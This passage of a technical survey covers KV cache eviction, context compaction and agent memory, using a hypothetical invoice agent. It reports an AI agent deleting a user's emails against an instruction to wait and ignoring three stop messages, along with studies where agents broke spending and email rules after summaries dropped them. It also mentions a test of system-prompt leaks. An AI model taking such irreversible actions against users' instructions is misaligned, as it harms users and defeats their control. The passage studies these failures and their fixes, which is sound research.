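*SelKV* (2026) tries to correct for this by taking the size of a token's value into account, since a token with high attention and a value near zero contributes little to the output. This describes the contribution correctly but is a poor guide to what deletion does. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives the output after a deletion, from which the change is

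$$o_{-i} - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

If an attention sink has 0.7 of the attention and a value vector of zero, deleting it multiplies the output by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A cache that ranked tokens by attention times value size would give this sink a score of zero and evict it.

*DropKV* (2026) instead ranks tokens by how much removing each one changes a single attention head's output, measured as the squared size of the change summed over a window of queries. This test takes far less compute than replaying an action, but it covers only the queries in the window.

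### An approval limit that matters once

The invoice agent's approval limit shows how accumulated attention can fail. Suppose one attention head has four tokens in its cache: "You" from the start of the system prompt, "5,000" from the limit, and the ordinary words "invoice" and "supplier". The agent handles four small invoices, and then one for $8,000. The attention weights are invented, and for simplicity the recent tokens are left out:

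| Step | "You" | "5,000" | "invoice" | "supplier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5, with all four kept | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

After step 4 the cache has room for only three tokens. H2O's rule evicts "5,000", which has by far the lowest total, and keeps the sink. With the full cache, "5,000" would have received the largest weight at step 5. Without that token, the other three weights rise to 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09.

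Suppose one number in each token's value vector pushes the model towards asking for approval, and that number is 4 for "5,000" and 0 for the other tokens. With an attention weight of 0.45 on "5,000", the head should output 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 for that number, but it outputs 0 once "5,000" has been evicted. If no other head or token carries the limit, the agent pays as if the user had set no limit. Replacing "You" with a line break would presumably have changed very little.

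Under Liu and colleagues' definition, "You" and "5,000" are pivotal at step 5 because their weights exceed the average of 0.25. Only "You" was pivotal earlier, so the persistence ratio is 50%. DropKV's formula wouldn't reliably help either, because it multiplies by the attention weight. A token that has not yet received attention therefore scores zero, however much it will matter later.

Real models have many heads, each with its own cache, so one bad eviction rarely has this large an effect, but the failure does occur. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that standard policies evict some instructions more than others, and that the model then fails to follow the evicted ones without any warning. It mainly measures whether the model reveals a system prompt that should stay confidential. The leak rate depended on the compression method and the order of the instructions.

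### Attention that comes and goes

Liao, Wang and colleagues (*G-KV*, 2025) measured how much the most-attended tokens change within a single output. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generate 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, and divided the last 512 tokens of each solution into four windows. For each window, they listed the earlier tokens that received the most attention, then checked how much of the last window's list appeared in the other three lists.

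The lists differed between windows, especially when they were shorter. A token could drop out of the list in one window and return in a later one. When each list held 55% of the tokens, almost 95% of the last window's list appeared in at least one of the three before it. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that important tokens have usually received attention before, but three random lists of that length would together contain about 91% of the tokens ($1 - 0.45^3$), so the overlap is weak evidence without a comparison to chance.

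Their remedy gives better evidence. Each token keeps the higher of its current score and its previous score multiplied by a decay factor, set to 0.8 in the main tests. With a budget of 512 tokens, adding such a score improved existing methods by 5% to 20%. But the memory is short for an agent. The system updates the scores after every 128 generated tokens, so a token's maximum score of 1 falls to 0.11 after ten updates, or 1,280 tokens, unless the token receives attention again.

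Jana, Nishad and Singh (2026), in *Moment-KV*, saw similar dips in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method adds new attention to a decaying total and evicts only tokens the model has generated, leaving the prompt intact. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions that the model answers in long outputs, with space for the prompt and 512 more tokens:

| Method | 4,000-token outputs | 8,000-token outputs |
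|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 59.6 | 53.4 |
| H2O | 51.6 | 38.9 |
| First tokens and most recent tokens | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| Moment-KV | 59.9 | 49.6 |

H2O did worse than a rule that ignores attention scores and keeps the attention sinks and the latest text, though the difference shrank to about a point or less with room for 1,024 extra tokens. Old tokens have had more time to accumulate attention, so in a long output they can displace newer ones. Some of Moment-KV's advantage over H2O may come from protecting the prompt.

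Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, try to predict persistence when a token arrives, instead of waiting for attention to accumulate. Each cached token gets a parameter $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which changes its attention weight during training to

$$\tilde\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\beta_i^{\,t-i}\, e^{z_{t,i}}}{\sum_j \beta_j^{\,t-j}\, e^{z_{t,j}}}$$

The exponent $t-i$ is the token's age. When $\beta_i = 1$, the factor stays at 1 and this is ordinary attention. After 500 tokens, the factor falls to 0.007 if $\beta_i = 0.99$ but only to 0.95 if $\beta_i = 0.9999$.

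A small network predicts $\beta_i$ once, from the model's internal representation of the token. Bui and colleagues train it so that the model with fading attention matches the full-cache model's output and predicts the training text, with a penalty when the factors add up to more than the memory budget. In use, the system ranks entries by their predicted future usefulness,

$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \beta_i^{\,s-i}$$

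and evicts the lowest. $T$ sets how far ahead it looks. A distant $T$ favours tokens with a high $\beta_i$ over tokens that are merely recent, although in the experiments the default was only two steps.

They justify the formula by assuming that a token in use always has a probability of at least $\varepsilon_i$ of falling out of use within the next $b_i$ steps. Its chance of still being in use therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\beta_i^{\,t-i}$, where $\beta_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)^{1/b_i}$. If the chance of falling out of use within 693 steps is one half, $\beta_i$ is 0.999.

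The approval limit fits this assumption badly because it can go unused for dozens of turns and then determine an action. Bui and colleagues allow for brief dips in attention by still counting a token as in use when it falls somewhat below the most-attended group. But the factor never rises again, so the network would have to identify the limit as worth keeping when the model first processes it. That seems possible because the network can learn from the token's meaning, whereas H2O depends on later attention that the token may not receive.

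They also measured how long tokens keep receiving attention, using 98 long conversations with images. In one head, 13.8% of tokens were still among some query's top 256 at least 4,096 positions after they appeared, and 3.2% were at about 16,000 positions. Heads differed widely, and a few kept attending to distant tokens much longer than the rest. An average over the whole model would hide those heads, which may be the ones an agent needs to follow an old instruction.

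### Future attention, faithful output and successful tasks

These methods have three different targets. Liu and colleagues' ratio and Liao and colleagues' overlap measure whether past attention predicts future attention. Zhang and colleagues state that they aim for an output close to that of the full cache, and Bui and colleagues also train towards that. The third target is task success, which almost all of the researchers report.

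Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, check all three. Their method, PRKV, treats attention as a graph in which each token links to the tokens it attends to. It then applies PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, by repeating

$$r_{\text{new}} = 0.85\, r\, Q + 0.15\, u$$

The vector $r$ holds the tokens' scores, $Q$ holds the attention weights between them, and $u$ holds starting scores that favour recent tokens. In each round, a token passes 85% of its score to the tokens it attended to. An email can therefore score highly because the agent's plan attended to it, even if the latest token attends only to the plan. Kim and Park multiply each token's resulting score by the size of its value, and give sinks an infinite score so that they always stay in the cache.

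In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, graph scores predicted which tokens would receive attention later better than four simple rankings, including direct attention. Evicting tokens from the cache by graph score also changed the model's output probabilities least, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

The gains on tasks were smaller. On a set of long-document tasks with half the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.5 with PRKV and 47.1 with an existing method called Expected Attention, compared with 45.4 with the full cache. On a harder set with 90% of the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 58.5 with PRKV and 58.9 with Expected Attention, compared with 95.4 with the full cache. Following attention through the graph may help, but the best existing method did about as well without it.

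Closeness to the full-cache output comes nearest to effect on an action, because both compare the model's probabilities with and without something in the context. Future attention involves no such comparison, and a sink would score very well on it. Task success compares results, which can stay the same when the action changes. It can also improve when eviction removes something harmful. In Bui and colleagues' test on long conversations about images, their method scored 4.09 with about 512 entries per head, compared with 3.57 for the full cache. They argue that irrelevant tokens had been diluting the attention to useful ones. (They had also trained the small network on conversations of the same kind, which may account for part of the gain.)

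Eviction can change an agent's action even when it barely changes the output on average. Suppose it lowers the probability of the right account number from 0.97 to 0.02 at one token and changes nothing at the other 999. The divergence at that token is about 3.7, but the average over all 1,000 is 0.004. A different policy that slightly altered the wording everywhere, with a divergence of 0.01 per token, would have a higher average but might not change any payment. Anyone using this target for an agent should therefore measure the probability of the action itself. Eviction also removes many tokens at once, so even a large change wouldn't show which segment caused it.

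Keeping the right tokens may not be enough in a long session. *PACE* (2026) notes that eviction leaves the remaining tokens at their old positions while the current position keeps increasing, so a definition from the start of the session ends up very far from the query. It renumbers the remaining tokens to keep this distance within a limit.

### What a cache hit shows

Prompt caching also stores keys and values, but it doesn't choose tokens by importance. Under Anthropic's rules, a cached prefix can be reused if it is unchanged and hasn't expired, regardless of whether the text affected what the agent did.

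In the invoice agent's 100-turn run, the metric note and the approval limit would each have 99 cache hits, assuming that no entries expire and nothing before them changes, even though the note affects no payment and the limit changes one. The account number first appears on turn 20, so the model has to process it from scratch on the same turn that it determines the payment. Its two cache hits come on turns 21 and 22, when it no longer affects any payment.

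Hit rates mostly reflect how an application arranges its text, so the wide range that Chang and colleagues measured could arise even if the text were equally useful in every application. Serving systems also reuse cached computation to save work. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes schedulers that prioritize requests likely to reuse a lot of it.

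Eviction can interfere with prompt caching. *IntentKV* (2026) points out that many eviction methods pack the surviving entries into a new, smaller cache. This works for the current request, but later turns can no longer match the old prefix. The ranking of entries also becomes outdated, because a later question can make early history useful again. IntentKV therefore leaves the surviving entries where they are.

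Jiang and colleagues describe several systems that never permanently evict entries. These systems move the full cache to the computer's main memory and keep only a compact index on the graphics processor to estimate which entries to fetch back. If the index matches the $8,000 invoice to the approval limit when the invoice arrives, the system can fetch the limit in time for the model to use it, though the step takes longer.

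## What summaries drop during long tasks

Summaries often drop rules like the invoice agent's approval limit, even though the model writing the summary, unlike a cache that evicts by attention score, can recognize that a rule will matter later. One user discovered this with her email in February 2026.

### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

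She explained that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her screenshots also show that she sent three messages within about two minutes telling the agent to stop, while it kept running deletion commands. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new ones, so compaction may be only part of what went wrong.

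Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered that it had to wait for her approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces its reply that it remembered the rule, had broken it, and had now written it into its memory file. This doesn't show that the rule was in the context during the deletions, because Yue's question repeated it. The explanation that the summary dropped the rule therefore rests on her own account. The AI Incident Database lists only one report of the event, a Business Insider article whose headline quotes her. Confirming the explanation would require reading the summary or rerunning the session with the instruction put back.

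Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a similar inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) to test whether compaction could have this effect. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool did not require further confirmation. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, without giving permission to delete anything.

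The researchers ran the agent to this point 20 times and continued each run five times, each with a different phrase, which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the user's first new message repeated the instruction, it deleted emails in 13.

Compaction kept the instruction in 5 of the 20 summaries. Each summary was used in five sessions, so 25 sessions had the instruction and 75 did not. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

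Repeating the instruction lowered deletions by 17 percentage points. This comparison is cleaner because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. The remaining 13% must have another cause, possibly the rest of the summary. In one session described by Wang and colleagues, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary presented the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent given both this summary and an instruction not to act has to reconcile the two. In one of the 13 failures, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

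The difference between 0 and 30 may also reflect how far the agent had got, since it had read much of the inbox by the time of compaction. Running sessions past 100,000 tokens without compaction would have tested this, but none were run. The result is also less certain than 100 sessions would suggest, because there are only 20 different summaries.

### Stating a rule and following it

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing constraints, including "use metric" and a rule that the agent must show a message before sending it. They inserted each one into 50 long histories of ordinary chats, agents using tools, and agents doing web research. In the main test, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message. GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint, and it agreed with a human on all 50 cases that both checked.

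An unweighted average of 17% of the constraints survived across 24 combinations of compaction method and history type, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods didn't have a model write a summary, and they kept almost nothing. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but 7% in chats. The chat histories combined more than a hundred conversations on average, which may make a rule from the first one look irrelevant. Because the results vary so much, we can't use this average to predict what a particular agent will lose.

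Summaries stayed roughly the same length however much history they replaced. Three combinations of model and prompt wrote between about 300 and 900 tokens, whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. For tool-using agents, up to about 90% of constraints survived when the history had 10,000 tokens, and fewer survived as it grew. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first user message in these histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. The early losses matter because users often state standing rules at the start.

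A summary can state a rule that the agent then ignores, and an agent can do the right thing without having the rule, so Wang and colleagues measured compliance separately from presence. After compaction, they sent a request that put the constraint to the test and offered the model two responses, one of which broke it. For instance, the user asks the agent to email Sarah, and the model can either show the draft or send it. They then calculated

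$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{best}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and $c_{\text{best}}$ is the rate when the constraint is placed after the summary, immediately before the request. A value of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means that compliance was the same as if the constraint had never been given.

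The table shows compliance in percent for three models that read the same summaries of tool-using agents' histories:

| Model | No constraint | Constraint in full history | After compaction | Constraint just before request | Effective retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 99.9 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 99.4 | 0.13 |

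For gpt-oss-120b, the calculation is (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 0.24. Without the correction, 58.5% would look like moderate success, although a model choosing at random would comply half the time.

Compaction explains only part of the shortfall. Even with the full history, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65% of the time, which is 0.36 on the same scale. The other two models did only slightly better with the constraint in a long history than without it, and they complied more often after compaction. A constraint that is still in the context but 100,000 tokens back may have little effect.

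The scale's zero point is also slightly off. The two methods that kept almost no constraints scored 0.05 and 0.08 on these histories, presumably because shortening the context changes a model's answers regardless of what the context contains. Summarizing a history that never had the constraint would give a better baseline.

Another of the researchers' tests is more relevant to agents, because agents act through tool calls. For six of the constraints, the researchers let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools available. The model complied 73% of the time with the full history, 32% after compaction, and 28% when it had never seen the constraint. In this test, compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. These rates exclude responses that the judge couldn't classify, but the gap between full history and compaction would still be more than 20 points if all of those responses were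 counted as violations with the full history and as compliance after compaction.

### Deleting the rule from a summary and restoring it

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, uses shorter sessions that always end with a request to break a rule. In one, the policy forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. There are nine such tasks, and a program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. The main experiment had seven models and 1,323 episodes, spread over seven conditions. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation in three of them, which have 27 episodes per model:

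| Model | Rule in view | After compaction | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 59 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 59 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 41 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4 | 63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| All | 0 | 30 | 47 |

If we take the rule in view as the best case, the bottom row gives an effective retention of (70 − 53) / (100 − 53) = 0.36. Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never seen it. Chen thinks this is because the summary leaves out the rule while making the pending task look normal. But DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction and 10 of 27 when it had never seen the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

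Three judge models also checked 81 of the compacted sessions, but one labeled the rule as lost every time, so its votes were uninformative. By majority vote, the rule survived in 18 sessions, none of which had violations, and was lost in the other 63, of which 40% had violations. This comparison alone can't show that losing the rule caused the violations, because summaries that lose the rule might differ in other ways too.

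In Chen's test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is a removal test on the summary itself, and the rule's effect on the forbidden action is 0.60. The test covers only one model, but it is the most direct evidence in the three compaction studies that a missing rule can change what an agent does.

GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't the cause there. But models often ignored constraints in Wang and colleagues' histories, which are about seventeen times as long. The zeros in the "rule in view" column probably hold only for fairly short sessions.

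GLM-5.1's good result in the table seems to come from the summaries it writes. Chen gave three models one another's summaries on five of the tasks. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. The model that acts also matters, since with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33%. A company that tests its agent with one model writing the summaries may get different results if it switches to a cheaper one.

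Five of the nine tasks involve organizational rules, such as writing emails only in English or buying nothing above $100. The other four involve norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organizational rules and 6 points for the norms. The summaries may well have dropped both kinds equally often. Deleting a written rule changes little if the model would refuse the request without it. For example, the coding agent Aider obeyed the ban on `os.system` even when the rule file was absent. Training does not teach a model a company's own spending limit, so the model can follow that limit only if it remains in the context.

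### Why rules are easy to lose

Summaries drop constraints partly because some harnesses don't ask for them. Anthropic's compaction prompt, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it, calls for a summary that lets the model continue making progress, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but it doesn't mention constraints. When the researchers added a sentence asking the model to preserve them, survival in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3, so most constraints were still lost. OpenClaw's prompt already has a section for constraints and preferences, but 15 of the 20 inbox summaries still lost the instruction.

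Summaries probably also drop rules because they are rarely used. Suppose each turn has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering a rule, and the rule's effect on that turn is 0.60, as in Chen's test. Its average effect per turn is 0.60/200 = 0.003. A note that the agent has checked the first 250 emails affects its very next turn. A model that keeps whatever will help with the next few steps will therefore keep the note and drop the rule, even though there is an 87% chance that the rule will come up at least once over 400 turns.

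This can't be the full explanation, because the inbox instruction applied whenever the agent might have deleted something, which was most of the time. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest more broadly that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without its constraints, though not correctly. For example, an agent can sort and delete newsletters without knowing that it was supposed to ask first. The idea fits the results, but none of the three studies tests it directly.

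### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues ran stronger models on much longer tasks, including reproducing machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from a copy the agent could run but not read (ProgramBench), and training small language models (PostTrainBench). They varied the token count that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models in the study compacted 15 and 28 times per run on average, and at the highest they compacted no more than about twice.

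Repeated compaction made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The experiment had only two runs per task in each setting, on three papers and two programs, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. It could have missed moderate effects, but repeated compaction seems unlikely to cause a large loss of performance for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on these tasks.

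In ProgramBench, the first user message forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything other than its own implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Across all their summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

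Once a rule is missing from one summary, the next summary has no source for it, so losses accumulate. But some of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 is probably due to a change in the mix of models. Claude averaged only about five compactions per run even at the lowest threshold, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models, which lose more rules.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to information the agent can recover after a compaction. Its code and notes are on disk, and it can still run the program it has to imitate, so it can work out what it has built and what is missing. The three rules, by contrast, were only in the conversation. Luo and colleagues similarly found that blanking an agent's notes after a reset hurt performance most when those notes were the only source of the customer's requirements.

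They also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't raise scores above those with ordinary summaries, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score to about 0.24. The file contains every rule, but an agent has little reason to look for a rule that its summary doesn't mention.

Salle and colleagues studied instructions that users give along the way. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests, probably in part because the models were stronger and perhaps also because the histories differed. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could do or change. A second judge model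 counted more losses overall (24.5%), but the contrast was the same.

The researchers take this as support for their explanation, since an agent can recover a specification from its own code. But these figures count what the summaries state, and the summaries stated 94% of the specifications even though the agent could often have recovered them from its files. An instruction such as "pause for review between phases" is frequently neither stated in the summary nor recoverable from the files. Summaries may keep the specified features because a list of finished and remaining work mentions them almost automatically.

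Losing a rule didn't clearly lead to more violations in these data. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Among all the constraints that did come up, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 that it had kept, a difference that could be due to chance. In ProgramBench, between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, which could also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

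These low rates are compatible with Chen's 40%, because all of Chen's sessions end with a request that would break the rule, and such requests can be rare in ordinary work. The effect of a missing rule is also hard to estimate from ProgramBench, because the summaries that drop rules come mostly from particular models, which may differ in how readily they cheat. Replaying the same runs with the missing rules restored would separate the effect of losing a rule from differences between models.

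### Keeping rules outside the summary

Summaries lose rules even when the prompt includes an instruction to keep them, so a harness can store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters to collect the rules. After each user message, this model checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last and, if so, adds a one-sentence version to a list. The harness puts this list after the summary.

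The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. For the chats, the best summary written under an explicit request to preserve constraints had kept 38%. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the rate when the constraint was stated just before the request. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds when there was only one message and at most 13 seconds for the chats, which had 257 user messages on average.

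The model captured 88% of constraints on actions, its lowest rate for any type, and these are the constraints that would stop an agent from deleting email. The percentages also don't measure how many one-off requests the model stored by mistake. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the procedure adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing a constraint the user has withdrawn. If Yue had eventually told her agent to go ahead, the list would still have contained the instruction to wait, though the model might have added her permission as a new entry. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents moved locked files more often when they kept outdated notes, so a list of old rules could also cause errors.

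Chen's version, called pinning, keeps a rule's exact wording and reinserts it after every compaction. In the main experiment, it reduced violations from 30% to 0% and added about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. It also worked when the relevant rule was among 15 others. Twenty rules of this length would take 940 tokens, more than the average summary in Wang and colleagues' tests. That is still small compared with a full context, and the text can remain in the prompt cache.

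A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allow, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit. With pinning, agents completed 99% of 84 such requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. Pinning only works if the harness can find the rule and quote it, so it doesn't cover expectations that the user never put into words.

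A simpler option is to put the rule somewhere that compaction doesn't touch. Chen placed the same organizational rules in different parts of the context for three models. Compaction didn't raise violations when the rule was in the system message and the harness preserved that message. It raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, and by 45 when it was an entry from the agent's memory. Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file afterwards, but a memory loaded into the conversation by the harness can disappear like any other text. The file protects the rule only if the harness loads it again after compaction, as Claude Code does with its project instructions.

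None of these methods guarantees that the agent will follow the instruction. The inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction had just been repeated. When an action is hard to undo, a company can build the check into the tool, so that the payment function rejects any amount above $5,000 until a person approves it. The limit applies even if the agent has lost every copy of the rule.

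## What memory logs and deletions can show

Moving a rule or a fact into a separate store protects it from compaction, but the agent may still fail to read it when it matters, or may read it and do nothing differently. Someone auditing the store could record four separate facts about each memory:

- The system stored it.
- A search, or the harness, placed it in the agent's context.
- The agent acted on it.
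- The result would have been different without it.

Software can log the first two automatically. The third requires someone to read what the agent did and decide where the idea came from. A log can't record the fourth, because it concerns a run that never took place.

A memory usually has to pass each stage to reach the next, but ReasoningBank's section of lessons raised success even when its content was nonsense. Stored text can therefore affect success without the agent acting on its content.

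### From delivery to use

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) measured how many memories reach the third stage. They ran a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs from 12 Python projects, with three memory systems. MemGovern provides a fixed collection of cards distilled from past repair discussions. Mem0 extracts facts from the conversation after each task, and TencentDB Agent Memory builds general principles and reusable procedures from earlier tasks. They tested Mem0 in two configurations, making four configurations in total, and ran each one four times on every task. This gave 8,000 runs with memory, which they supplemented with 2,000 runs without it.

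A second language model then read the recordings and rated each entry that had reached the agent's context:

| Rating | Question |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the text apply to the task, or to what the agent was trying to do at that moment? |
| Accuracy | Does the recorded evidence confirm or contradict it? |
| Novelty | Did it add anything to what the agent could already see? |
| Influence | Did the agent act on it, use it to open a fuller version, merely mention it, or none of these? |
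| Effect | If the agent acted on it, did the action help, do harm, or make no difference? |

Influence is the hardest to judge, because an agent may do what a memory recommends for other reasons. In an example from the judge's instructions, an agent first reads a memory at step 6 that says a function needs a delay between retries, then adds the delay at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the judge records no influence. If it had only asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the code at step 4, the judge counts the memory as acted on, even though a capable agent could have worked out the delay unaided. A positive rating therefore establishes the third fact but not the fourth.

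The judge rated 172,194 entries. About 6,500 (4%) were relevant, and the agent acted on 714 (0.4%). Of the entries it acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and 213 had an unclear effect. Depending on the system, 51% to 80% of the relevant entries had no established use. Some of these repeated what the agent could already see, but about half or more contained something new.

TencentDB's block of general working principles resembles the invoice agent's metric note. The system inserted the block into every model call, and it made up 26% of the memory text that TencentDB delivered. The judge rated the block relevant in all 1,996 runs that received it, but the agent acted on it in 9, and it helped in 5.

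Deleting everything the agent didn't act on could remove entries that lead it to useful text. In MemGovern and TencentDB, about 2,200 previews and catalogue entries led the agent to open a longer text, which the judge rated separately. Full procedures made up 86% of TencentDB's helpful entries and 2% of its delivered text, but the agent often found them through the catalogue.

The ratings also undercount warnings. Standing constraints often work by preventing something, but the judge's rules don't count a warning as a benefit if the failure it describes never happens. This rule is reasonable when the only evidence is a recording, since the agent might have avoided the failure anyway. For example, if a log contains no email deletions, an instruction not to delete emails may have worked, or the agent may never have been inclined to delete any.

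Of the entries that the agent acted on, it first acted on 52% at a later step than the one where it first read them, and on 11% at least five steps later. An audit that checked only the next action after a read would miss these delayed actions.

### Helping without changing the result

Memory made almost no difference to how many tasks the agent solved. The four memory configurations solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of tasks on average, compared with 73.0% without memory. Individual runs without memory ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. The extra model usage raised the cost per task by 9% for MemGovern and 293% for TencentDB.

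This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 421 helpful entries. Those entries appeared in only about 5% of the runs, and in two-thirds of these the agent had solved the same task all four times without memory. A memory might help the agent find the bug sooner in such a task, but the result would probably have been the same. Of the 383 runs with a test result in which a memory helped, 89 still failed. Memory did harm in 16 runs, 5 of which succeeded.

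Looking only at changed results would be just as misleading. In 71 runs, the agent solved a task it had failed in all four attempts without memory. It acted on a memory in only 7 of those runs, so most of the successes were presumably due to luck rather than the memory system.

I would treat the judge's counts as rough. Xu and colleagues checked that the judge had read the passages its ratings depended on, but they didn't measure how often its ratings agree with people's. A rating of "no influence" means only that the judge found no evidence of influence, and a memory could have shifted the agent's choice without leaving a trace in its words or commands. Some of MemGovern's cards came from earlier attempts at the same problems used in the benchmark, and three such cards account for 7 of its 84 helpful entries. Still, errors in the judge's ratings would have to be very large to turn 0.4% into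 a substantial share.

### Where memory fails

In question answering, most failures seem to come earlier, when the system searches for the memory. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. They stored the conversations as raw excerpts, extracted facts or summaries, and searched each form in three ways: by similarity of meaning, by keywords, and by pooling both sets of results and having a language model pick the best. Every search returned five entries.

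Retrieval failures occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination. On another 4% to 8%, the search returned at least one relevant memory but the model still answered wrongly, which the researchers call a utilization failure. With raw excerpts and the combined search, the memories improved 79% of answers.

Switching the search method changed accuracy by 11 to 28 points, and switching the storage format changed it by 8 to 13. (The paper's text gives 3 to 8 points for storage, but its accuracy table shows larger differences.) Raw excerpts gave the highest accuracy with two of the three search methods, even though no model was needed to write them.

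"Retrieval failure" here includes both questions for which the search missed an answer that was in the store and questions for which the extracted facts or summaries had left out the detail. A better search would fix only the first kind. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure the two separately, and they tested only one model.

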